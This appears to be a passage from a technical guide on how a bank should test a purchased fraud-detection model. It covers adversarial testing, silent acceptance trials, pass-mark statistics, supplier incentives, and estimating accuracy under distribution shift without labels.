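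Testers learn as they go, so to keep the comparison fair, half should start with A and half with B. They should record whether a method that worked for one fraud also works for others, because a fraudster has to develop a reusable method only once. When three people make 100 attempts, those attempts are not independent, so the bank should look at each tester's results separately. If one tester accounts for most of the successes, the average understates what a skilled fraudster could do.

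The test in the table needs at least 1,600 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. A small bank could cut the test to 20 frauds per model, or share the cost with the supplier's other customers, who face the same attackers.

### What a finite test can say about an open-ended opponent

Fraudsters outnumber the testers, can always work longer, and can wait for better tools. So one could object that such a test proves nothing about security, and that a good result might even do harm by giving the bank false confidence.

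The first half of the objection is correct about conclusions drawn from failed attempts. If testers fail to get past the model after 16 hours, someone else might still succeed in one, so the test doesn't establish a firm minimum for the time needed. But if they succeed in four hours, the bank knows that people with their skills and knowledge need at most four hours.

No defence offers a firm lower limit, but organisations still have to choose between defences. Apruzzese and colleagues start from the principle that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, and that the purpose of security is to increase the resources an attack requires. Testing laboratories, for example, rate safes by how many minutes they withstand people with tools, and a buyer can use the rating without believing that the safe is impossible to open. The comparison makes fraud models look somewhat more secure than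 they are, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while a way past a model may work at every bank that uses it.

An upper limit is often enough for the bank's decision. If testers with no inside knowledge get most frauds past model A in an afternoon, the bank can reject A, or keep a second check behind it, without knowing what the best criminals could do. If both models pass the test, the bank has learned less. It can still compare them if the testers tried equally hard on each, but it shouldn't treat either result as a guarantee of next year's recall.

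A measured cost of evasion also goes out of date. Saul and colleagues expect malware attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as attackers gain AI tools that automate the work, and the same tools could make a fraudster's work cheaper. In the earlier example, halving the highest cost of evasion from €200 to €100 cut the 95% detector's recall from 57% to 19%. The bank should therefore date the result and repeat the test when fraudsters' tools change, even if the model hasn't.

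## The buyer's own trial

A buyer can test a model on its own cases, and hospitals that did this with Epic's models mostly measured lower performance than Epic did. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several of these models. For Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, the average AUROC was 0.76 across three outside studies and 0.89 at Epic's own test sites. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the AUROC was 0.61 in outside studies and 0.77 at Epic's sites. Results also varied among the outside studies far more than chance would explain, so one hospital's test is a poor substitute for another's.

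The most useful trial is an acceptance test, in which the buyer sets a pass mark beforehand and adopts the model only if it reaches that mark.

### The steps of an acceptance test

For the bank buying a fraud model, the test would go like this:

1. **Obtain a frozen model.** The supplier hands over one fixed version, ideally as a sealed copy. The bank records the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that it can later check that it is installing the version it tested.
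2. **Fix the measure and the pass mark.** The bank writes down what counts as fraud, how many frauds the model must catch, how many false alarms it may raise, and how long the bank will wait for complaints. It sets the threshold on its own earlier payments, because a supplier's default may not suit them.
3. **Collect payments made after the freeze date.** The bank takes all of them or a random sample. Staff shouldn't pick out interesting ones.
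4. **Run the model silently beside the present system.** The new model scores each payment as it arrives, and the bank stores the score with the time. The present system still makes every decision, and nobody acts on the new scores.
5. **Wait for the outcomes.** Many customers notice a fraud only when they read their statement, so the last payments in the trial need as long to mature as the first.
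6. **Decide.** The bank compares the results with the pass mark it wrote down in step 2.

Published evaluations often skip the first two steps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 27% of the studies reported the model's version and only 22% calculated how many cases they needed. A hospital that reads a study that doesn't report the version can't be sure that the results apply to the version on sale.

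If the bank already has a fraud system, it can also count the frauds that only the new model caught. Recall alone may mislead, because a new model adds nothing if it catches the same frauds as the existing system. For sepsis, the equivalent measure is how early the alert comes. Wong and colleagues found that when Epic's second version caught a case, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic, depending on the health system.

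Silent running also exposes practical faults unrelated to accuracy. The live feed may lack a field that the model needs, or scores may arrive too late to stop a payment. *High Time for Pathology AI* says a silent run can check reliability, speed and data compatibility, but can't directly show whether a tool saves staff time. A silent run also can't show how fraudsters will respond, because the model isn't blocking anything yet, so the bank still needs testers who try to beat it.

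### Choosing the pass mark

Suppose the trial contains T frauds and the model catches each one with probability α, independently of the others. The probability that it catches at least θ of them, and so passes, is:

P(pass) = the sum, for i from θ to T, of C(T, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(T − i)

C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i frauds out of T. With 100 frauds, the formula gives:

| Pass mark | True recall 90% | True recall 85% | True recall 80% |
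|---|---|---|---|
| 83 caught | 99.0% | 76.3% | 27.1% |
| 86 caught | 92.7% | 45.7% | 8.0% |
| 90 caught | 58.3% | 9.9% | 0.6% |

When a supplier claims 90% recall and the buyer tests the model on 100 positive cases, 86 detections is a better pass mark than 90. A model that really has 90% recall would fail a mark of 90 about 42% of the time by chance, but would fail a mark of 86 only 7% of the time. The lower mark still rejects a model with 80% recall 92% of the time.

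No pass mark in the table separates 90% recall from 85% well. The bank would need about 350 frauds to tell those two apart as reliably as a mark of 86 separates 90% from 80%. It should therefore first decide how low a recall would make the purchase a mistake, and then work out how many frauds it needs.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. If each version the supplier submits has a true recall of 80% and is tested on fresh frauds, the chance that at least one of three passes is about 22%, compared with about 8% for a single version. Extending a trial after a near miss has a similar effect. If the bank allows retests, it should compensate by raising the pass mark or using more frauds.

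### How many payments to label

If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the bank needs about 50,000 labelled payments to get 100 frauds on average, but about half of all samples that size will contain fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 100, it needs about 58,500 payments. It could instead agree beforehand to continue the trial until it finds the hundredth fraud. At the European card-fraud rate of 0.015%, an average of 100 frauds would require about 670,000 payments.

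A bank that handles two million payments a year would collect 100 frauds in about nine days at the higher rate and in four months at the lower one. Nine days is too short, because a few gangs may commit most of the frauds in a single week. The bank would learn more from 100 frauds spread over three months.

False alarms need a separate calculation. Suppose the bank can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n genuine payments would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So zero false alarms in about 3,000 genuine payments shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3/n.)

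However, a trial that allows no false alarms would often reject good models. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have about a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 2,995 payments. The larger trial that the bank needs for recall solves this problem. With 49,900 genuine payments, the bank could allow up to 38 false alarms and still have 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.05% would raise about 25 and almost always pass.

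### When one ring commits many of the frauds

The binomial formula assumes that each fraud is a separate test of the model. Frauds by the same ring often use the same method, so the model tends to catch all of them or none.

Suppose one ring commits 40 of the 100 frauds in the trial, the other 60 are unrelated, and a model with 80% recall has an 80% chance of recognising the ring's method. If it misses the ring, it can't reach the pass mark of 86. If it recognises the ring, it catches all 40 of those frauds and needs only 46 of the other 60, which happens 79% of the time. It therefore has about a 63% chance of passing, compared with 8% if all the frauds were independent. A model with 90% recall passes 90% of the time, so the trial does little to distinguish the two.

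When rings are of similar size, a standard correction gives the number of independent frauds that would carry the same information:

effective number = T / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frauds per ring, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two frauds by the same ring. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always catches or misses whole rings. With 100 frauds in rings of five and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 33. If the model catches 90 of the 100, the usual 95% interval for its recall is 83% to 94%, and the corrected interval is about 75% to 96%.

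The bank usually won't know every ring, but it can identify many of them from shared devices, merchants and delivery addresses. It can then calculate the interval by resampling whole rings instead of single frauds. Genuine payments are also grouped by customer, and one customer with unusual habits can set off dozens of false alarms. In hospital data, the same patient may appear several times.

### Comparing two suppliers

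A bank choosing between two models should run both on the same payments. Suppose that supplier A's model catches 270 of 300 frauds and supplier B's catches 255, or 90% against 85%. If the bank had tested them on separate sets of 300 frauds, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about −0.3 to 10.3 percentage points, so the models might be equally good. With the same 300 frauds, the bank can also see where they differ:

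| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 250 | 20 |
| A misses | 5 | 25 |

Both models got the same result on 275 frauds, so those cases don't help show which is better. Of the other 25, A caught 20 and B caught 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The interval for A's lead narrows to between 1.8 and 8.2 percentage points. Pairing helps because both models are tested on the same frauds, so neither can get a harder set by chance.

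The comparison is fair only if both models raise about the same number of false alarms, so the bank should set both thresholds before the trial, on the same earlier payments. If fraudsters have had time to adapt to the existing model but not the new one, the comparison favours the new one.

The table also shows that a bank that bought both models would catch 275 of the 300 frauds, only five more than with A alone, and would have to handle the false alarms from both. Buying both might have been worthwhile if the other model had caught more of the frauds that A missed.

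Buyers can rarely find a comparison of this kind in the literature. Of the 131 studies of eye-image products, only 10 compared two or more products directly, and only 50 were independent of the manufacturer. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested detectors of bleeding in the brain on the same archived scans, but two of the three suppliers asked to stay anonymous, so a hospital can't use the results to choose among the three products.

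### Keeping the cases from the supplier

In the brain-bleed comparison, the researchers gave the scans to each supplier and collected the results. This design depends on the suppliers' honesty, though nothing suggests that any of them misused the scans. A supplier with the trial cases could tune or train its model on them, or have staff examine the difficult ones. The cases would also no longer be new to the supplier in the bank's later trials.

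With a sealed copy of the model, the bank can run the trial without sending anything out. If the supplier offers only a scoring service, the bank has to send it the payments, but a silent trial on live payments still gives some protection because nobody knows at the time of scoring whether a customer will later report a payment as fraud. The bank should store each score immediately, refuse later corrections, and keep the labels to itself until the trial ends. If it normally reports fraud cases to a pool that the supplier runs, it should hold back the ones in the trial.

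Testing the model on last year's payments from the bank's archive, where the outcomes are already known, avoids the wait but gives weaker evidence. The supplier may have trained on those payments through a shared pool, and the records may contain fields that staff filled in later, such as "card replaced". The bank's staff can also adjust the sample or the pass mark once they know the result, even without meaning to. And an archive test can't reveal problems with the live feed.

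The archive is still a good place to start, because testing on it is cheap and it may hold thousands of frauds. If a model does badly there, the bank can usually drop it without running a silent trial. Good results are less informative, because most of these faults make a model look better than it is.

Neither kind of trial gives complete labels. If the current system blocks a payment, for example, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

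### A silent trial in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent silent trial of a commercial model at seven hospital trusts in England. The model, from Annalise.ai, looks for up to 124 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. The trusts wanted it to move X-rays with possible lung cancer to the front of the queue, and they first had to decide which abnormalities should trigger this.

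The researchers ran the system silently, with its output hidden from staff, on 13,802 X-rays that general practitioners had requested in June and July 2024. To measure recall, they used a separate archive of 1,282 patients with lung cancer, whose X-rays dated from about 2020 to 2022. Using the 32 abnormalities the clinicians chose, the system flagged 95.9% of the cancers in the archive and 21.6% of the X-rays in the silent run.

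The 21.6% directly measures the share of X-rays that would have moved up the queue at these hospitals. A broader set of 41 abnormalities would have flagged 37.9%, so the trusts could also see how much work looking for more abnormalities would add. They could not have learned these figures from a supplier's test elsewhere.

The recall figure is less reliable. The archive includes only cancers where the original radiologist reported an abnormality that needed follow-up, so the figure doesn't cover cancers that radiologists overlooked. The clinicians also chose the 32 abnormalities after seeing how often each appeared in the archive, and the researchers then calculated recall on the same patients. This probably inflated the figure only slightly, because the archive had over a thousand cancers and the clinicians had few options to choose from.

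The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that 1% of patients in the silent run had cancer, rather than waiting to find out which ones did. They estimated a false-positive rate of 20.9% and a precision of 4.4%. The false-positive rate hardly depends on the assumption, because nearly all the flagged patients must have been free of cancer whatever the exact number. But precision would be about 2.2% if 0.5% of patients had cancer, and about 8.9% if 2% did. The silent run should have contained about 138 cancers, so matching it to later diagnoses would have let the trusts measure recall directly on recent patients.

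Bramley and colleagues include staff of Annalise.ai and of the company whose platform ran the system, so the trusts did not run this trial independently of the supplier. They used it mainly to configure the product, and it is better suited to that than to deciding whether to buy.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as recall and AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the hospital's patients. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is now developing some.

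One trial in social services did wait, although its model was built for the purpose, not bought. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how researchers froze a model on 1 September 2022 and had it list the 100 people most at risk of homelessness. Over the next 12 months, 22 of them used homelessness services, close to the 20 or so expected from earlier tests. The existing system was still operating, and 12 people on the list received help with their rent. Some of them might otherwise have become homeless, which would make the model's true precision a little higher than 22%.

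### What a trial does to the supplier's incentives

A trial may also change which model the supplier delivers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, study this as a game in which the seller knows how good each model is and the buyer doesn't. It has three stages:

1. The seller advertises several models, each with a price and a claimed quality.
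2. The buyer orders one of them or walks away.
3. The seller decides whether to deliver the model the buyer ordered or a worse one. Without knowing which it is, the buyer decides whether to pay for a test and what pass mark to use. A buyer who tests pays for the model only if it passes.

Quality here is the share of cases that the model gets right, and the earlier binomial formula gives the chance of passing. Better models need more training data, with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the seller will deliver either the model that the buyer ordered or the worst one available, because a seller who cheats saves the most by delivering the worst model.

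Let p be the price and U₁ the value to the buyer of the worst model. A test can save the buyer at most p − U₁, the loss from paying full price for the worst model. If the test costs more than that, the buyer never tests and the seller always cheats. If the test is affordable but too inaccurate to deter cheating, the seller still always cheats, and the buyer's best response is to reject whatever the seller delivers.

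When the test is both cheap and accurate enough, neither side can settle on one course. If the buyer always tested, the seller would be honest, and then the buyer could save money by not testing. But if the buyer stopped testing, the seller would cheat. In equilibrium both therefore act at random. With δ_r and δ₁ as the chances that the ordered model and the worst model pass, the seller cheats with probability:

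P(cheat) = [(1 − δ_r)(U_r − p) + C_T] / [(1 − δ₁)(p − U₁) + (1 − δ_r)(U_r − p)]

At this rate of cheating, the buyer gains exactly as much by testing as by not testing.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a bank orders a model with 90% recall for €250,000. That model would be worth €300,000 to the bank, while the worst model, with 80% recall, would be worth €50,000. The bank chooses the pass mark that is best for it.

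| Frauds in the test | Cost of the test | Best pass mark | Chance that the supplier cheats | Bank's expected gain from ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €10,000 | 84 | 7% | €33,000 |
| 100 | €30,000 | 86 | 18% | €5,000 |
| 25 | €30,000 | 22 | 25% | −€13,000 |

If the bank could see the quality directly, it would gain €50,000. A more expensive test leads to more cheating because the bank runs it only when cheating is common enough to justify the expense. A test with only 25 frauds is so unreliable that the bank does better not to order, and even an honest supplier loses the sale. Even a perfect test wouldn't eliminate cheating. If it cost €30,000, the formula would still give a cheating rate of 15%.

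The supplier also loses from this mistrust, because buyers won't pay full value for quality they can't check. Li and colleagues conclude that cheaper and more accurate tests benefit both sides. A good supplier therefore has a reason to offer a sealed copy and help with the trial, and a refusal is somewhat suspicious.

One example shows that a test can be almost free and still useless. The better model is worth 1,000 to the buyer and costs 10, the worse one is worth 11 and costs 9, and a test costs 0.0001. Suppose the buyer orders the better model and receives the worse one. Even if the test reveals the swap, rejecting the model would be irrational, because keeping it leaves the buyer 1 ahead. The seller knows this and always cheats. The buyer's best option is therefore to order the worse model and gain 2, although the better one would have yielded a gain of 990.

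In both examples the buyer decides after ordering whether to run the test. A bank could instead commit in the contract to run the test and reject any model that fails. In the €30,000 example with 100 frauds, the supplier would then have no reason to cheat. The bank would pay for the test every time and sometimes reject a good model by chance, but its expected gain would still rise from about €5,000 to about €16,000. Fixing the pass mark beforehand can therefore deter the supplier from cheating as well as keep the bank's own staff honest.

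### When quality is not a fixed number

Li and colleagues assume that each model has a single level of quality, which the seller knows and which is the same in the advertisement, the buyer's test and later use. Their numerical examples fit this assumption well. They trained five image classifiers on between 10,000 and 50,000 pictures from one standard collection. When testing was free, about 300 test cases left the buyer nearly as well off as full information would. Each part of the assumption can fail under distribution shift.

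An honest supplier may have measured 90% recall on its existing customers' frauds without knowing that the model would catch only 76% of frauds at this bank. The bank would be right to reject the model, but failing the test wouldn't show that the supplier had cheated. The threat of a test couldn't have made the supplier deliver anything better, because deterrence works only on what the supplier knows and controls. A small test on the bank's payments before the contract would help both sides more than that threat.

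A model that passes can also get worse later, when new kinds of fraud appear or fraudsters learn to evade it. In the game, the seller receives the full price once the model passes, so it has no reason to care how the model performs afterwards. The binomial formula covers only the trial period.

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also replace it after the trial. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such substitution among resellers of access to large language models. These "shadow APIs" claim to pass requests to well-known models such as GPT-5, often from users in countries that the developers don't serve. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a check for patterns characteristic of the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored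 84% when the researchers used it directly and about 37% through each reseller.

A failed check doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know anyone's intent. Most of these services have anonymous owners, so this market is a poor guide to how often an established supplier of fraud-detection models would cheat. But any buyer who sees only outputs faces the same difficulty. The researchers note that a service that passes their checks once may behave differently later. A bank with a sealed copy of the model can compare the file's hash with the one it recorded before the trial, but a bank that uses the supplier's service has no file to check.

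## Estimating accuracy when labels are missing

A bank checking how well a fraud model is doing this month has this month's payments and scores, but few of the labels. Some labels are delayed, because a chargeback (the reversal of a disputed payment) comes only after the cardholder has noticed the fraud. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that lenders likewise learn of a default only months after making the loan. Other labels are selective, meaning that an earlier decision, such as blocking a payment, determines whether anyone ever sees them.

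Experts can supply some of the missing labels, but the work is slow. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, an investigator would need to review 50,000 payments to find about 100 frauds, which would take more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes per payment.

Unlabelled payments are easy to get, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from them. Their methods also need older labelled cases, usually the supplier's, and an assumption about how the old and new cases are related.

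### Reweighting the supplier's cases

Under covariate shift, only the mix of payments changes, so the bank can correct the supplier's test result by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that are more common among its own customers. This is importance weighting. If p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probabilities of input x at the supplier and at the bank, then:

error at the bank = E_S[w(x) × loss(x, y)], with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

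The average E_S runs over the supplier's labelled cases, and the loss is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose there are just two kinds of payment, and the supplier's test gave these results:

| | In person | Remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's payments | 1,600,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Frauds | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Frauds caught | 147 | 123 | 270 |
| False alarms | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
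| Share of supplier's payments | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of bank's payments | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 | |

After weighting, the 300 frauds count as 525 and the 270 caught count as 442.5, so estimated recall falls from 90% to 84%. The 20,000 false alarms count as 40,000, so the false-positive rate doubles to 2%. From its own data, the bank needed only the share of payments that are remote, not any labels.

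The corrected figure is less precise than the original. Because the remote frauds count six times as much as the others, the 300 frauds provide about as much information as 199 equally weighted ones. Much more precision is lost when the bank's typical payments were rare in the supplier's data. If the supplier's data included no payments of some kind that the bank handles, weighting can't correct for their absence.

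A supplier can provide a table like this one without revealing any single payment. When there are hundreds of inputs instead of two groups, the usual method is to train a second classifier to distinguish the supplier's payments from the bank's, then calculate the weights from its output. This requires putting individual records from both sides in one place, which many suppliers will refuse to do.

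### Working back from flags to fraud

Handling label shift requires even less from the supplier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. They ask what the true rate of pneumonia is now.

Label shift leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, so with π as the new base rate:

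share flagged = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the model's recall is 80%. If it flags 0.1% of patients in normal times, its false-positive rate must be about 0.02%. If it then flags 5% of patients, about 6.2% of patients have pneumonia. The hospital can calculate precision and overall accuracy from this new base rate.

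Lipton and colleagues solve the same equations for any number of classes by inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes, the matrix has no inverse when recall equals the false-positive rate, because flags then carry no information about the true class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes versions that use the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no answers.

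For rare frauds, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. At the European base rate of 0.015%, a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 1.013% of payments, nearly all of them genuine. With a false-positive rate of 1.01% or 0.99% instead, the formula would give a base rate of 0.004% or 0.026% from the same share of flagged payments. A supplier would have to measure the false-positive rate for the bank's kind of customer to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

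A new fraud method distorts the estimate more, because it violates the assumption that frauds look the same as before. Suppose that 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and that fraudsters learn to evade the model, so that recall falls from 90% to 45%. The model now flags fewer payments, so the formula gives a base rate of 0.1%, and the bank would wrongly conclude that fraud had halved.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can also make the estimate very wrong. For example, when 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.18% of payments, with 15% precision. One month the flagged share doubles. Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the base rate must have risen to 1.5% and precision to 58%. Under covariate shift with the flag as the only input, flagged payments are as likely to be fraudulent as before, so precision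 is still 15% and the base rate is 0.38%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves with a similar example that no single method can give the right estimate in both cases.

### Using the model's confidence

Most models give a score, and a model tends to make more mistakes on cases where its score is close to the borderline. Garg and colleagues turned this into a method called average thresholded confidence. It has two steps:

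1. On labelled validation cases from the supplier, find the confidence level t for which the share of cases below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On the buyer's unlabelled cases, take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

If the model gets 80 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, the threshold t is set so that 80 cases score below it. If 150 of 1,000 new cases score below t, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The supplier can set t and give the buyer only that number, but the buyer must then trust it and needs access to the model's scores.

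In tests on images and text, the estimates were typically within 1 to 7 percentage points of the true accuracy under natural shifts. They were worse when the new images showed subtypes that were missing from the training data, such as new breeds of a known kind of animal. On four image collections with unfamiliar subtypes, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 when the subtypes were familiar. A new fraud method is similar to an unfamiliar subtype, so the estimates are likely to be less accurate when fraudsters change their methods, which is when a bank most needs them.

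A broader test has since been less favourable than these 2022 results. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this general kind, including average thresholded confidence, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets, none of which contains payments. Most methods tracked true performance well on images with artificial damage, such as added noise, which earlier studies had mostly used. They generally failed under natural shifts, such as a change of camera location or of the people in the pictures.

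The method estimates overall accuracy, which hardly changes even if a model misses every fraud, because fraud is rare. If a fraud looks just like a subscription renewal, the model gives it a confident "genuine" score, and the method counts that prediction as correct.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on held-out data from the original distribution against their accuracy on shifted data, and found that the points often lay close to a straight line. Where this holds, the model with the best held-out accuracy is also likely to be the most accurate on the shifted data. But finding the line, and so predicting how accurate a model will be, requires labels from the shifted data, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out.

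Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way around this for neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, which can be checked without labels. When the models' accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of models did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A buyer with several models can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and apply it to a model's held-out accuracy to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

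On a collection of satellite images, for instance, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121 after a probit transformation, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. For a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 86.5% on the new ones, compared with 85.5% from the line through the true accuracies.

Users can also roughly check whether the estimate is reliable by seeing whether agreement rates lie on a line. On images of cancer tissue from a new hospital, neither agreement rates nor accuracies did, so a user could have seen that the estimate was unreliable. Where both lay on a line, estimates were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on average.

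A bank will rarely be able to use this method, because the supplier would have to provide several models and a labelled validation sample, or run the calculation itself. Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests, and many models for tabular data are, like random forests, built from decision trees. Models can also agree because they share a mistake. If every model learned from old frauds that small monthly charges are genuine, they will all classify the new frauds as genuine.

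Later work found that the line can slope the other way. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images after adding many wrong labels and a misleading link between region and label. Among the models that fitted the wrong labels perfectly, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The correlation was positive without the wrong labels and among models that hadn't memorised them. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar cases but lowered it on new ones.

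Fraud data also contain wrong labels, because unreported frauds stay in the records as genuine payments. Wrong labels are probably far rarer in fraud data than in this experiment, but a buyer still can't assume that a supplier's most accurate model on old data will be its best on new data.

### Correcting for outcomes nobody saw

So far the supplier's own labels have been complete. In practice, they come from payments that some bank approved, loans that a lender granted or tests that a doctor ordered. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error at a new site when the old site's labels are selective and the mix of cases also differs. They treat the model as a black box. Their method rests on four assumptions:

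- Among the old site's cases with the same recorded inputs, whether a label exists has nothing to do with what the outcome was.
- Cases with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome at both sites, which is covariate shift.
- Every kind of case at the old site had some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of case is vastly more common at the new site than at the old one.

Let D be 1 if a case has a label and 0 if not, let π_S(x) be the chance that a case with inputs x gets one, and let L be the model's loss. Then:

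error at the new site = E_S[ p_T(x)/p_S(x) × D/π_S(x) × L ]

If a kind of payment is three times as common at the buyer's bank as at the old banks, and the old banks saw its outcome half the time, it gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6.

Multiplying estimated weights makes results unstable, so Ulichney and Coston's estimator also uses a model of the loss. The estimator averages this model's predictions over every unlabelled case at the new site, then uses the weighted labelled cases from the old site to correct for errors in those predictions. Ulichney and Coston fit the weight and loss models on separate data from the cases they evaluate. The remaining bias depends on products of these models' errors, so it is small if each model is fairly accurate.

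They tested this on records from intensive-care units in the United States, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different patients. In the main test, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes and decided which ones to hide, so they knew the model's true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical total error was among the lowest, but at each hospital either at least one simpler method did about as well or the uncertainty was too large to tell.

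They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, the uncorrected error figure from the first hospital was well below their estimates for two of the others. Nobody knows the true error at those two hospitals, because some patients were never tested, so this comparison can't show which figure was closer.

Neither of the first two assumptions can be tested from the data. In simulations that broke them, every estimator became increasingly biased. The assumptions can fail when, for example, a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell in a way the record doesn't capture, or a bank's investigator declines a payment after an odd phone call.

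Fraud systems often break the third assumption. If a bank declines every payment above some score, it has no outcomes for those payments, and weighting cannot recover them. The bank could fix this by approving a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise decline. Each one approved would then count as 100 payments in the estimate. The bank would lose some money to fraud, so it would probably cap the size of the payments it approves this way. It would then still learn nothing about the payments above the cap that it would otherwise decline.

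### Faults in the data feed

Inputs can also change because a computer system has broken. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will leave. But recorded activity also falls if the system fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

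The study compared ways of estimating the model's F1 after each kind of change, including importance weighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old labelled one and reuses the old label, which makes sense if only the way cases are recorded has changed. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true F1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
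|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly set to zero for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for the kind of change it assumes, but for other kinds it did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore handle the two causes separately. They reproduce the fault on old labelled data, for instance by blanking the same share of ages. They then reweight the old cases using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, run the model on them and score the results.

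When data were deliberately removed from the subscriber records, this method estimated F1 with an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. It was usually the most accurate on other datasets too, although assuming no change gave a slightly closer estimate of F1 on loan defaults with missing data.

The researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the user had identified them, which is easier than finding a real fault. Even then, in a twelve-week example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unknown.

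A bank can use this approach without the supplier's data. It needs its own old labelled payments, such as those from an acceptance test, and permission to run altered copies of them through the model. The bank should run this check before blaming the supplier for a fall in accuracy, because the cause may be a broken data feed that belongs to the bank.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments from last month and no labels yet. The model flagged 100 of them, and 90 of those are frauds. In one possible world, A, the model missed 10 frauds, so its recall is 90%. In another, B, the payments and scores are the same, but another 200 unflagged payments, all small monthly charges, are also frauds. The model then caught 90 of 300 frauds, so its recall is 30%.

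Any method that uses only old data and last month's unlabelled payments gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate e. The two true values are 60 points apart, so e is at least 30 points off in one of them. Randomised methods have the same problem, because their estimates have the same distribution in both worlds. Having the supplier's entire training set or the model's weights wouldn't help either, since these are also the same in A and B.

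Unlike the earlier argument about exposed test sets, which compared two models, this one changes only the labels. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the data and assumptions together determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if they also determine the probability of each label for each input. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictions.

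If world A matches the past, none of the methods above would detect a problem in world B. The mix of inputs is the same, so importance weighting changes nothing. The share of flags is also the same, and therefore so is the estimated base rate. The model's confidence and its agreement with other models don't change either. World B could arise through concept drift, or because fraudsters have learned to make their payments look like subscriptions. Any unlabelled data become less useful for detecting the problem as fraudsters copy genuine payments more closely.

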